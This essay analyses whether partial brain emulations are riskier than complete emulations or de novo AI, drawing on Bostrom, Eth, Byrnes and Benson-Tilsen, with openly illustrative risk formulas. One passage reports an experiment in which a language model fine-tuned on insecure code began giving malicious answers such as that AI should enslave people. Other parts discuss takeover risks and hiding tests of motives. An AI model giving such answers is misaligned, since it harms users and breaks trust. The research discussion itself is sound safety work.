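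Saving backups would solve only part of the problem. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that an emulation could have "partial deaths", in which someone destroys it and restores it from a backup, and it loses only the memories formed since the backup. On this view, a reset after a five-minute test might matter little, but a reset after a year would erase friendships, skills and perhaps a change of heart. So the long tests that could best reveal a faulty learning rule would also do the most harm when they ended. Keeping every version would avoid deleting any at the time, but Bradley and Saad point out that it would multiply the number of minds created for the company's purposes, and someone might still delete them later.

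Testers could try to prevent suffering by watching for brain activity that accompanies pain in people. But a partial emulation might enter states that no healthy human brain has ever been in, and neuroscientists might be unable to interpret them reliably. Removing the circuits for pain could damage the emulation's ability to function. It would also make the test less informative, because the project would be testing a different mind from the one it meant to use.

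Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give an emulation like Emma at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a person's. They argue that even a 1% risk would need to be justified, much as an airline would have to justify exposing its passengers to that level of danger.

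Their figures apply less clearly to a partial emulation. A model of a cortex without a brainstem might feel nothing, or it might feel something nobody knows how to recognise. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging the treatment of virtual animals. This is a sensible starting point for an emulated mouse, which people can compare with a real one. It gives less guidance about an enlarged mouse cortex trained to write software, because no real animal is much like it.

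Consent would help in some cases. The woman who volunteered for a scan could agree to a programme of tests beforehand, and her emulation would remember agreeing. The emulation might still change its mind, and researchers who took consent seriously would have to let it withdraw. Emma, however, can't consent to the process that creates her, and by the time she can agree to anything, the company has already shaped what she wants.

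Tests for hidden motives are harder to reconcile with consent, because they work best when the subject doesn't know about them. Psychologists sometimes deceive volunteers too, but normally explain the deception afterwards. If testers reset the emulation, they would erase its memory of the explanation, so they could deceive it in the same way again.

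## Is this riskier than other routes to advanced AI?

A partial emulation could be very hard to test and still be no riskier than the alternatives, because AI that copies nothing from the brain is also hard to test. How much the valley matters depends on what people would build instead.

### Bostrom's ranking

Nick Bostrom made the best-known comparison in *The strategic picture* (2014), a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*. To make a point about research policy, he hypothetically ranked complete emulation safest, de novo AI second and neuromorphic AI last. He called emulation only the "supposed best outcome".

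He argues that people who aim for the best outcome may get the worst. He calls two technologies coupled if developing one strongly tends to lead to the other, either as a necessary step or as an obvious next one. If work on emulation produces neuromorphic AI first, the funders of that work would have done better to settle for de novo AI.

How strong the coupling must be for this to hold depends on how far apart the three outcomes are. Let E, D and N be the chances of catastrophe from complete emulation, de novo AI and neuromorphic AI. Let q be the chance that an emulation project leads to neuromorphic AI instead of an emulation. Aiming for emulation is the safer choice only if

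q < (D − E) ÷ (N − E)

With invented risks of 10%, 30% and 50%, q has to be below 50%. Bostrom gives no figure for q. He considers the strength of the coupling debatable, since emulation might not need major new theory. But he thinks a project's accumulated data and cortical models would have a good chance of making neuromorphic AI possible first.

He explains his low opinion of neuromorphic AI in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Ideally, developers would understand their system well enough to prove theorems about how it will behave as it becomes more intelligent. Working from first principles would tend to make them develop that understanding, whereas borrowing from biology lets them succeed without it, much as a student can pass an exam by copying a classmate. He objects to brute-force methods, such as evolving programs on huge computers, for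 the same reason.

That is an objection to copying anything one doesn't understand, including a whole brain. Complete emulation avoids it only because the copy should inherit a person's values, which would make up for its makers' ignorance. Bostrom also expected a cruder kind of emulation to arrive before a faithful one and to produce a "distorted human-ish mind", but he did not rank it. Such a mind may be safer than de novo AI if it has kept most of the person's values, but it belongs near the bottom of the ranking if it has lost them.

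### The J-curve

Daniel Eth agrees that neuromorphic AI is probably the least safe of the three, and he explains why with a J-curve that combines two effects. He argues that the first effect steadily lowers safety as a system becomes more like a brain, because the system gets messier and it becomes harder to give it values of the developers' choosing. The second raises safety as a system comes to resemble a human brain especially closely, because, he argues, such a system already contains human values such as compassion. Eth based both effects on argument, without data.

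A toy version shows what the valley depends on. Let h be a system's likeness to a human brain, from 0 to 1, and let

safety = 0.5(1 − h) + 0.9h⁶

The first term stands for ease of alignment and the second for inherited values. Safety is 0.5 for a system with no likeness to the brain, falls to about 0.24 at h = 0.62 and reaches 0.9 for a complete emulation. It doesn't return to 0.5 until h is about 0.89, so a project that stopped at 0.8 would have built a less safe system than one with no likeness to the brain.

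All these numbers are invented, and h assumes a single scale of brain-likeness, which doesn't exist. But changing the formula shows which assumptions matter:

| Assumption | Formula | Safety at h = 0 | Lowest safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human values arrive very late | 0.5(1 − h) + 0.9h⁶ | 0.5 | 0.24, at h = 0.62 |
| Human values arrive somewhat late | 0.5(1 − h) + 0.9h² | 0.5 | 0.43, at h = 0.28 |
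| Human values arrive steadily | 0.5(1 − h) + 0.9h | 0.5 | 0.5, at h = 0 |
| Values arrive very late, and de novo AI is less safe | 0.2(1 − h) + 0.9h⁶ | 0.2 | 0.11, at h = 0.52 |

If a system gains human values steadily as it becomes more like the brain, every step makes it safer and there is no valley. If it gains them somewhat late, the valley is shallow. The last row shows that the valley also can't be very deep if de novo AI is already very unsafe. Someone who thinks de novo AI will probably end in disaster therefore has less reason to fear that a partial emulation would be worse.

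Human values would probably appear earlier in a scanned adult, who already has a lifetime of habits, than in a piece of cortex that a developer trains from scratch. The valley is therefore probably deeper for neuromorphic AI and trained cortex models than for flawed copies of particular people.

### Three routes compared

The three kinds of system do not rank in the same order on every aspect of safety. The costs below use the earlier estimates for Nvidia H100 chips.

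| | De novo AI (language models) | Partial emulation | Complete emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of values | Human text, then further training by developers | Surviving human drives and habits, plus whatever developers trained in | The person scanned |
| Ease of inspection | Researchers can identify some concepts and hidden aims | Neuroscience helps with innate drives but not with parts filled in by machine learning | Neuroscience helps with innate drives, but nobody can yet read beliefs or plans |
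| Ease of correction | Retraining is routine, though it can have odd side effects | Retraining may make the system less human | Persuasion may work as it does on people, but editing a brain is risky |
| Speed of improvement | Fast | Slow for a frozen emulation, possibly fast for a cortex that developers enlarge and train | Probably slow at first |
| Running cost | 8–16 chips | About 16 chips at mouse size, 20,000 or more at human size | 10,000–40,000 chips |

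The distinctive problem with a partial emulation is that the first and third rows interact. Nobody would know how much of the person's character had survived, and more training, the obvious way to fix a fault, could remove some of what was left. A partial emulation isn't the worst in every row, however.

The case for complete emulation is also weaker than it first appears. Bostrom examines three supposed advantages, one of which is that people already know what human minds can and can't do. He finds this plausible for an unmodified copy, but notes that people couldn't use that knowledge to predict how the copy would respond to attempts to make it more intelligent. Competent designers who cared about safety might be better able to predict how an AI built to be understandable would change.

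The second supposed advantage is that emulations would have human motives. An imperfect emulation might lack them, and a perfect one might be selfish or cruel, as people can be. Even if a project chose to emulate someone exceptionally virtuous, Bostrom doubts that anyone could foresee how that person would behave after becoming much more intelligent, in surroundings unlike any a human has known.

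The third is that emulations would take longer to become vastly superhuman. Eth argues that the first emulation would be about as capable as one person, and none of the billions of people with that level of intelligence has taken over the world. De novo AI might be far more capable than any human from the start. Improving an emulation would also be slow because its design is so tangled, which would give people time to stop it if something went wrong. However, Salamon points out that people could improve emulations by trial and error. *Superintelligence 27* also questions whether the emulation route would be slower, since there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress there.

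The slowness would not apply to every partial emulation. Someone who extracts a cortical circuit and trains a larger version could replace the parts that make a brain hard to upgrade.

### Do language models weaken the contrast?

When Bostrom and Eth compared these routes, the usual worry about de novo AI was that programmers would have to write down human values. In 2017, Eth asked how anyone could explicitly specify fairness or happiness, and called the task Herculean.

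Language models have made that part of the problem look easier. They have learned what people mean by fairness from vast amounts of human writing, and they can discuss hard moral cases sensibly. According to the memo on emulation and the AI transition, alignment researchers probably would not need an emulation as a reference copy of human values, because language models already contain a detailed picture of those values and researchers can also ask people. A language model is close to the left-hand end of Eth's graph, yet it has picked up something of human values in a way the graph leaves out.

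A system can know what people value without sharing those values, as Steven Byrnes's sociopathic acquaintances did. An experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026 suggests that the good behaviour of language models can be fragile. They trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of answering programming requests with insecure code and no warning. Afterwards, it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave people. The original model did not do this, and neither, for the most part, did a model trained on the same code in examples where the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

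Writing careless code for years would not lead most programmers to favour enslaving humanity. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human text to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and that the training changed which kind it imitated. Human text is therefore a source of bad motives as well as good ones. But in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse this kind of damage. Nobody could repair a person's character so easily, or expect to repair an emulation's that way.

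Text may also come to influence de novo AI less, because developers increasingly train language models by rewarding them for completing tasks. In the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes calls the combination of reward-based learning and search a "terrifying way to build AGI". He says nearly everyone in those fields ignores which rewards would produce good motives, because they can make a capable system without knowing. He has the same worry about AI based on the cortex.

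Language models also undermine Bostrom's reason for preferring de novo AI to neuromorphic AI. He hoped that people who worked from first principles would understand what they were building. Developers of language models instead train very large networks and then try to find out what the networks have learned, which is much closer to the brute-force approach he criticised. In the toy formula, learning from human text raises safety at the left-hand end of the curve, while this lack of understanding lowers it. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

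A developer could also train a brain-derived system on human text, and the system might then know as much about human values as a language model does. Developers of language models would still have the advantage of years spent learning how their systems fail, how to correct them and how to examine their internals. Some of that knowledge might not apply to a cortex model, and its developers would be starting again with a system that might learn much faster.

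On present evidence, a capable partial emulation looks less safe than a complete emulation of a decent person. A trained cortex model also looks somewhat less safe than a language model of similar ability, but that judgement rests mainly on inexperience with brain-derived systems and could change. Byrnes argues that if people can be nice, a sufficiently human-like AI can be too. A developer who worked out the innate drives behind compassion and built them into a cortex model might produce something safer than any language model. However, those drives will probably take longer to understand than the cortex.

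### One dangerous transition or two?

Even perfect emulation would leave the danger of a later transition to de novo AI, which Bostrom expects to end up more powerful because its designers don't have to follow the design of the human brain. If emulations come first, humanity has to survive both their arrival and that later transition. If de novo AI comes first and goes well, emulation can follow under its protection.

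He reasons similarly about molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical ability to build things atom by atom. He thinks it might be better for superintelligence to come first, even if it is the riskier of the two, because it would reduce the risks from nanotechnology, but not the other way around. If nanotechnology came first, people would face the full risks of both.

The comparison with emulation fails if emulations would make de novo AI safer. Let D′ be the risk from de novo AI when emulations already exist, with D and E as before. Emulation first is the safer order only if

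(1 − E)(1 − D′) > 1 − D

With the invented risks of 10% for emulation and 30% for de novo AI, D′ must be below about 22%, so emulations would have to remove roughly a quarter of the danger from AI to make up for the danger they add.

Bostrom sees several ways they might. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he argues that:

- the second transition would be less explosive, because fast and numerous digital minds would already exist;
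- controlling AI is probably easier for minds closer to it in ability;
- the group that led in emulation might have a longer lead over its rivals, and so more time to develop AI undisturbed.

He concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the overall effect is unclear once one adds the second.

Eth is more confident. He agrees that the second transition would be the more dangerous one, and he thinks emulations matter mainly because they could handle it better than anyone else. A project could upload people who were unusually intelligent and ethical, and early public debate about whom to upload would favour such people. Their emulations could run faster than biological humans and give an AI far more feedback about what people want. He argues that if a team like that could not build safe AI, an ordinary human team would be even less likely to succeed.

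Much of this depends on speed. Eth cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think 1,000 times faster than people. Salamon uses the same figure to suggest how useful a lead could be. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country, and at 1,000 times human speed, a four-year lead would provide 4,000 years of thinking time. At five times human speed, the practical limit the memo estimates, it would provide 20 years. That is still valuable, but it's a much weaker reason to accept an extra transition.

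Running many emulations at once could partly make up for their limited speed. A hundred emulations would need about two million H100s, or 5% of the world's forecast supply at the end of 2026. Running them around the clock for a year would cost about $35 billion and give 500 years of continuous thought. Chips should be much cheaper by the 2040s, but communication between them would still limit speed. At 1,000 times human speed, each step of the simulation would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, less time than a message takes to travel between chips.

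Eth recognises that competition might also spoil his plan. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work and employers copy the most profitable ones. Hanson expects those emulations to be smarter, more careful and better at coordinating than most people today, which would help. But employers would select them more for profitability than for virtue, and firms under pressure might skip precautions when building AI.

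Reaching a complete emulation wouldn't by itself end the risk from partial ones. Salamon says competition might eventually lead employers to engineer job skills separately from the other things that normally come with a human mind. People who already had complete emulations would then be making partial ones on purpose. Eth concedes that the existence of emulations might also make neuromorphic AI easier to build, though he hopes that intelligent emulations would see the danger and avoid it.

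The second transition also makes the condition on Bostrom's coupling stricter. If emulations reduced the risk from de novo AI to 10%, the emulation route would carry a total risk of 19% instead of 10%, and the highest acceptable chance of getting neuromorphic AI by mistake would fall from 50% to about 35%.

### De novo AI is far ahead

De novo AI is so far ahead that a human-scale emulation of any quality is unlikely to come first unless AI research stops. This limits the choice among the three routes that the comparison has so far assumed. *Superintelligence 27* lists several conditions that favour promoting emulation, including an expectation that emulations and AI will arrive at about the same time. Few people who have looked at the forecasts now expect that.

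The valley could still matter in three situations.

**A halt to AI development.** Emulation researchers working without advanced AI would probably need a pause of about 20 years. If the pause had a 5% chance of ending each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting that long. If useful partial emulations arrived after ten years, the pause would have a 24% chance of ending after that but before complete emulations existed. AI developers would then be free to use the partial emulations, and there would be no emulated people to help. The 5% is only an illustration, but any pause that might fail would include a period when this could happen.

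A pause might also cover the wrong kinds of AI. In the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes predicts that people who become alarmed about AI will support narrow restrictions on whatever kind seems about to become dangerous, which at present means language models. Researchers working on other designs could then present themselves as allies who also dislike language models. He says that almost everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous of this research already describes it in terms that suggest safety. A ban limited to language models could therefore push talent and money towards brain-derived AI. Byrnes thinks the broad social disapproval Benson-Tilsen hopes for is extraordinarily unlikely to develop.

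**A useful discovery about the brain** would probably go straight into existing AI systems. The result would be a mixture of de novo and neuromorphic AI, more capable than before and perhaps no easier to control. In 2014, Bostrom listed questions that brain research might answer for AI, such as how working memory stores structured information and whether the cortex has a standard processing unit. AI developers have since built very capable systems without waiting for answers, but they might still find some of those answers useful.

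**Advanced AI that builds emulations.** Salamon raised this possibility in her talk, suggesting that people might use an AI they only partly controlled to make emulations, which could then help to make a more sophisticated AI. The memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates how long the first step would take if AGI arrived tomorrow:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Working out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
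| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months |
| Scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 months |

These stages have to happen mostly in sequence. The memo estimates that they would take about six months in total if almost everything goes right and the project spends about $10 billion on equipment, but that they could easily take more than a year. Even a superintelligent AI would have to wait one to three months for each batch of laboratory neurons to mature. A cautious project might also want to try monkeys before people.

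In this scenario, partial emulations would exist for only a few months, when more capable AI already existed. Their abilities would therefore add little to the danger, and AI developers would have little reason to copy parts of them. The greater risk would be misplaced trust. People would presumably want emulations at that point because they didn't fully trust their AI and hoped a copied human would judge it soundly. A hurried project might give authority over the AI to a copy whose learning rules were slightly wrong. Nobody would put an obviously disturbed copy in charge, but one that seemed normal for its first few weeks could approve an AI that the original person would have rejected.

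## Can the dangerous stage be avoided or shortened?

Several people have proposed ways to get past partial emulations quickly or to stop AI developers from using them. Most of these proposals help with only one problem, either the agent threat or extraction, and some make the other worse.

### Scanning before understanding

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that the risk probably depends on the order in which researchers make their discoveries. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be broadly safer if it arrived sooner, because computers would be slower and the effects would be more gradual.

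At today's prices, a human emulation would cost an estimated $40,000 an hour to run. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, that would fall to about $156 an hour in 20 years, less than a senior professional charges. Hardly anyone could afford to copy an emulation that worked today, but one that first worked in the 2040s could have thousands of copies within months.

They also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. A large and varied group would presumably be harder for any one mind, or its owner, to dominate. They consider this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

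A related model, Sandberg's (2014) *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, helps to test both ideas. It draws random dates for the arrival of adequate computers, scanning and neuroscience, and assumes that emulation becomes possible when the last of them arrives. Sandberg ran it 100,000 times, and half of the successful runs produced a human emulation before 2064.

| Last to arrive | Share of runs | Share with older computing data | Likely result |
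|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 56% | 32% | Long warning, as animal emulations work first |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Many copies of a few people |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | A sudden breakthrough, perhaps after people have stopped paying attention |

The shares change a lot with the data, and Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses. The consequences in the last column are more useful because they show that the two recommendations conflict. Scanning brains before understanding them means neuroscience arrives last, and by then computers may be so cheap that a million dollars would pay for a huge number of emulations at once. If computers arrive last, the same money would pay for one at most. Today's brain models are limited by data rather than computing power, so the gradual arrival that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped for already looks unlikely.

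For partial emulations, however, a late breakthrough in neuroscience has an advantage. If good brain scans were already in storage, an emulation project could use the breakthrough as soon as anyone else. If sufficient computing power arrived last instead, researchers would know how to emulate a brain for years before they could do it, and AI developers could use that time to build less computationally demanding systems on the same principles.

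Nobody yet knows what a scan must record. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes the main danger as scanning a human brain and then finding that the scan missed an important molecule. Scanning destroys the brain, so it could not be scanned again. A project that scanned many people early might spend tens of billions of dollars on scans that no one could ever run.

### Nanoscale probes

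Eth would instead speed up the development of nanoscale neural probes. These hypothetical sensors would be small enough to record what happens inside a synapse, and researchers could place large numbers of them in a living brain. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them, because much of the brain's processing happens at that scale and slices of dead tissue can't show a synapse working.

Neuromorphic AI needs a conceptual understanding of the brain more than it needs the details that probes collect. Eth therefore argues that better probes would remove an obstacle to emulation that neuromorphic AI doesn't face. He supports speeding up emulation only if doing so doesn't make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first.

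Probes probably wouldn't meet that condition. By Eth's own account, they would greatly benefit neuroscience, one of the two main things neuromorphic AI needs. A device that could record synapses changing in a living animal might also be the best way to discover how the cortex learns.

Suppose, for illustration, that neuromorphic AI would otherwise arrive in 2045 and emulation in 2060, and that probes bring them forward by three and ten years. The gap shrinks from 15 years to eight, but neuromorphic AI still comes first, now in 2042. Whatever the dates, probes would have to speed up emulation by more than the original gap to change which technology arrives first. Otherwise they shorten the dangerous period but also make it start earlier.

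### A secret project

One way to prevent extraction would be to put all the research into a single large, well-funded organisation that published nothing until it had a complete emulation. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen considers this somewhat implausible and compares it with AI safety research. He thinks the researchers who worked openly on how AI systems think sped up AI, while those who kept to themselves were too isolated to solve the problem. He expects an emulation project to face the same choice.

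Staffing estimates support his view. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation. The memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and, at its peak, 1,500 to 4,000 workers. A secret project would therefore need several times as many people as the whole field has now, and its rivals would notice if the field's best-known scientists stopped publishing.

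Most of those workers would prepare tissue or build microscopes and would learn nothing that an AI developer wanted. But suppose 200 people knew the important results, the project lasted ten years, and each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them in any year. The chance of no leak would be

0.999^(200 × 10) ≈ 14%

If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking each year, the project would have an 82% chance of keeping its secrets. Governments do keep some secrets that long, so the plan isn't hopeless. However, Benson-Tilsen points out that people can also learn from just knowing that something is possible. A rumour that the project had a working piece of cortex might be enough to make others try to build one.

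Eckersley and Sandberg, by contrast, tentatively favour open science and free software. They think open research would make the technology safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, but that openness may be more dangerous if computers are hopelessly insecure. They find some reason to expect that the computers can be secured. They also think emulation would be much more destabilising if computing time turned out to be easy to steal.

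The argument for openness applies better to complete emulations than to partial ones. Running a stolen human emulation would require about 20,000 chips, which are hard to take without anyone noticing, but a mouse emulation needs only about 16. And an AI developer who wants only the brain's methods doesn't need to steal anything if a project publishes them. Openness would let outsiders check a project's work, which helps with the threat from non-human agents, but it doesn't protect against developers extracting the brain's methods.

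### Copying and nothing else

A project might instead try to avoid learning anything worth extracting. It would copy a brain without looking for general principles, and if the copy didn't work, it would close down and share none of its results. But as Benson-Tilsen argues, any real project would probably take shortcuts that involve building and studying partial models.

The memo suggests that most differences between people lie in their wiring, not in the rules by which their neurons respond and change. If so, a project would need to work out the rules only once, and anyone with another brain scan could then reuse them. The rules, which a copy-only project can't do without, are therefore also the knowledge that others could most easily apply elsewhere.

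A stricter version would leave those rules alone and emulate only fast electrical activity, on the theory that the dangerous part of the brain's design lies in the slow chemistry of learning. Benson-Tilsen replies that this gives up most of what makes an emulation worth having. But he lists it among the ways he could be wrong, since an emulation frozen in this way might be both useful and fairly easy to make.

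The promise to close down also looks hard to keep. By the time a project knew it had failed, it might have spent billions of dollars and built a brain model that did something impressive. Its funders would want to sell the model or keep improving it, and its staff would take what they knew to their next jobs.

### Davidad's uploading plan

If nobody can hide or skip the partial stage, a large enough effort might still shorten it. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, presented such a plan at a Foresight Institute workshop. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of his talk, quotes him as calling it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The aim is to upload AI safety researchers and run them faster, which might be more trustworthy than giving their work to a language model.

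Davidad begins with a common argument that a scan can ignore most of a cell's machinery outside its membranes and synapses. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond more quickly still. Chemicals can't diffuse much farther than the tiny gap at a synapse in that time, so everything else involved must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes, so the processing behind thought must take place in membranes and synapses.

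He adds that a scan must capture more than the shapes of membranes and synapses. Proteins embedded in the membrane control how a neuron responds, and he would bet that at least dozens of kinds behave differently enough to matter. The scan has to measure how much of each kind is present all over every neuron, and he is about 70% confident that this will be an obstacle. He is about 30% confident that glia, the brain's other main type of cell, will also need studying before anyone can emulate a working human mind.

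He considers two ways of imaging the brain:

- Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue, would use fluorescent tags to mark the proteins. Labelling dozens of proteins would mean washing the tags out and adding new ones many times over, or joining several dyes into a kind of coloured barcode. Davidad isn't sure the chemistry would work.
- X-rays from a particle accelerator penetrate deeply. One estimate cited in the discussion is that they could image a human brain in about a year. But they can distinguish very few kinds of tag, so this would work best if the size of a synapse turned out to reveal nearly everything about it.

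The one-year estimate is also far from current practice. According to the memo, one X-ray method has so far imaged only specks of tissue and, at its present speed, would take millions of years to image a human brain.

Another participant was more worried that the project would never connect its scans and models to living tissue well enough to learn from its mistakes. Researchers might keep adjusting parameters and get excellent fits that hid a bad model. The suggested remedy was to practise on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record all of an organoid's activity, slice and scan it, and see whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recording. This test would be quick to repeat, but an organoid has no behaviour to check. With a worm, researchers could at least test whether the upload remembered where the original had learned to find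 food.

The opening argument identifies what a brain needs for quick reactions but allows a scan to leave out the slower chemistry of learning. This gap matters more here than the choice of microscope. Davidad thinks the densities of receptors at synapses store much of what people remember, so his scan might preserve a researcher's knowledge at the moment of death. But it wouldn't show how those densities change. Without that information, the plan would produce a frozen emulation that couldn't retain new learning, so an emulated safety researcher would be of little use, however fast it ran.

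AI could help, but the participants thought it would speed up image analysis and the modelling of neural activity first, then microscope design, and microscope manufacture and repair last. Modelling might therefore advance faster than scanning, the reverse of the order that Eckersley and Sandberg recommend.

Few experts expect a crash programme to succeed soon. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that workshop participants rated emulation as potentially the most valuable contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, respondents' reasons for doubt included the poor record of past projects. One cited part of Europe's Human Brain Project, which took ten years and fell short of its goals. The survey concludes that emulations, if they ever arrive, will probably come in the distant future,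 after AGI, or both. A crash programme that stalled would leave behind better tools and many partial models, which is the outcome Benson-Tilsen fears most.

### Working up through animals

Any responsible project would practise on animals first. The commenter who debated Benson-Tilsen about mice thought it obvious that a project should start with fruit flies, move on to mice and perhaps small primates, and only then try to emulate a person.

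Emulating animals first would let researchers find out early, and at little risk, whether some molecule or process matters, because brains share an evolutionary history. Researchers could also tell whether they were making progress. The commenter pointed out that people of ordinary ability can check whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse, whereas nobody knows how to check whether a theory of AI alignment is correct. Mice also learn and form lasting memories, so a project could look for the slow drift that a faulty learning rule would cause, and compare the emulation with living mice of the same breed.

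None of this satisfies Benson-Tilsen, because other people could take each animal model and train it for their own purposes. Animal tests therefore work well against the agent threat but poorly against extraction.

The commenter also guessed, admittedly without evidence, that a project able to emulate a chimpanzee could probably emulate a human without understanding anything more. If so, human emulations would soon follow the most dangerous animal model, perhaps in the time it takes to scan a human brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* raises a similar possibility, that crude simulations might help researchers build better ones and so speed up progress unexpectedly. Faster progress would shorten the dangerous stage but leave less time for the tests that animals are supposed to provide.

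A project could reduce the problem by starting with flies and zebrafish. These animals have nothing closely resembling a mammal's cortex, so researchers could use them to test much of their scanning and modelling without giving AI developers a cortex to enlarge. This would help only until the project moved to mammals, as any project aimed at humans eventually must.

### The dispute over connectomics

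Steven Byrnes would deal with the problem by focusing research on the brain's steering subsystem, the source of innate drives such as compassion. He wants much more money for connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect, because he expects it to help people understand this subsystem.

A wiring map would help researchers decide which groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem to study next, but they would still have to characterise each group through slow laboratory work. Byrnes concedes that a map wouldn't label the cells that produce compassion, so people would also need a theory of what to look for. He expects a map of the cortex to add little to what smaller studies have already found.

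His argument rests on a wider claim that developers can't build AGI without learning how to make a system pursue goals effectively, so someone will eventually work that out whatever safety researchers do. Developers don't need to know which goals to give the system in order to build it, and they may never learn this unless someone deliberately studies it. On this view, work on innate drives adds little to AI's abilities and is unlikely to happen by default.

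Benson-Tilsen distrusts this kind of reasoning because of its record. Many people have accepted a small acceleration of AI for the sake of a large gain in safety, and he thinks the results were bad and that funders failed to foresee them. He compares the situation to a used car lot. One of the cars is probably a good deal, but a buyer who can't tell which one should go elsewhere.

Byrnes replied that one still has to examine the particular argument, or else dismiss every warning of catastrophe because earlier ones proved false. He thinks speeding up AI should count heavily against research, but not so heavily that no benefit could outweigh it, and that a standard forbidding even the slightest risk would rule out nearly all published safety research. His example was a paper Benson-Tilsen had co-written on logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics. Benson-Tilsen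 agreed that the paper failed the standard and said that, with hindsight, it probably shouldn't have been published.

Benson-Tilsen's deeper objection is that research on goals may be safe only because it avoids the hard part. A mind that becomes much more intelligent will reconsider what it wants, and he doesn't think anyone can predict the result without understanding how intelligence works. Byrnes answered that parents don't solve this problem before handing the world to their children. They try to raise good people and accept that they can't foresee what those people will decide. Benson-Tilsen thought the comparison failed because children are human and so start with human values, whereas an artificial mind need not.

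Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes also differ on the risk of speeding up AI. Benson-Tilsen expects AGI later than most people do and hopes to delay it further. As a rough illustration, he said he would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. Byrnes would probably refuse that trade too, but he doesn't think connectomics requires it. He thinks the risk that connectomics will speed up AI is above zero but low enough to be well worth taking.

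How much a research programme must improve safety to be worthwhile depends on how much it shortens the time before AGI. Suppose, as an invented example, that each extra year adds one percentage point to humanity's chance of surviving AGI's arrival. A programme that shortens that time by two years must then add at least two points to be worthwhile, while one that shortens it by a day need add only about 0.003 points.

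Byrnes has the stronger argument about connectomics. He gives specific reasons why wiring maps would reveal more about drives than about learning, while the used car argument applies equally to good projects and bad ones. The valley exists because people expect to understand the cortex long before they understand the innate drives, and his programme is the only proposal that would narrow that gap directly, by working on the drives. But his case is weaker for human brains than for mice, because scientists know much less about the human cortex. It also doesn't support a project aimed at full human emulation, whose dangers he accepts.

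One compromise would be to map only the hypothalamus and brainstem at first, which would give AI developers very little of the cortex. Byrnes might find this map too limited, because it would miss the connections through which drives shape what the cortex learns. If researchers still learned a lot from it, that would be good evidence that the benefits and harms of this work can be separated.

### A day sooner

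The memo offers the only figure for what emulation research costs in time, its estimate that $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. One can get a similar result from two of its other numbers. If the world spends $1 billion a year on relevant neuroscience, and neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, then

($100 million ÷ $1 billion) × 3% × 365 days ≈ 1.1 days

The answer falls to about six hours with spending of $4 billion a year. It rises to nearly four days under the memo's alternative assumption that neuroscience has a one in five chance each decade of revealing something fundamental.

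Even a day of delay isn't obviously negligible compared with the expected benefit, which the memo puts at about 0.003 percentage points of risk reduction per billion dollars, or roughly three in a million for $100 million. If a year of delay is worth one percentage point of risk, a day is worth about 27 in a million, or nine times as much. If a year is worth a tenth of that, the two are roughly equal.

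The calculation also omits several factors that matter for partial emulations. It treats every dollar alike, although the last $100 million spent before a working emulation would presumably reveal far more than the first. It counts how soon advanced AI arrives but not what kind, so it would show no harm if emulation research shifted developers towards brain-derived designs without changing the arrival date. The memo explicitly sets aside whether emulations would have moral status.

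Its most important assumption is that ordinary AI research continues. Neuroscience's share of progress is small mainly because AI companies are making so much progress by other means. If a pause cut that other progress by 90% and left neuroscience untouched, the share would rise from 3% to

3 ÷ (3 + 9.7) ≈ 24%

Emulation research would therefore matter most to the pace of AI at the very time when its supporters would most want to do it.

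### Limits on publication

Short of a secret project, researchers could agree to withhold the most dangerous results. Benson-Tilsen says the obscurity of the brain's algorithms currently protects humanity, and he opposes work that would noticeably weaken that protection. He would consider publishing a mouse connectome a step in the wrong direction because it would probably make partial emulations easier to build. Byrnes had some role in a think-tank essay favouring connectomics, and he says a White House document on funding priorities later cited the essay.

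A selective rule looks more practical than a general one. A journal or funder could allow papers on scanning methods and innate drives but restrict measured learning rules and working models of mammalian cortex. The field has fewer than 500 people, so informal agreement might be possible. But much of the relevant work comes from many thousands of neuroscientists who don't see themselves as building emulations. A rule that covered all of them would hold back research on memory loss and epilepsy.

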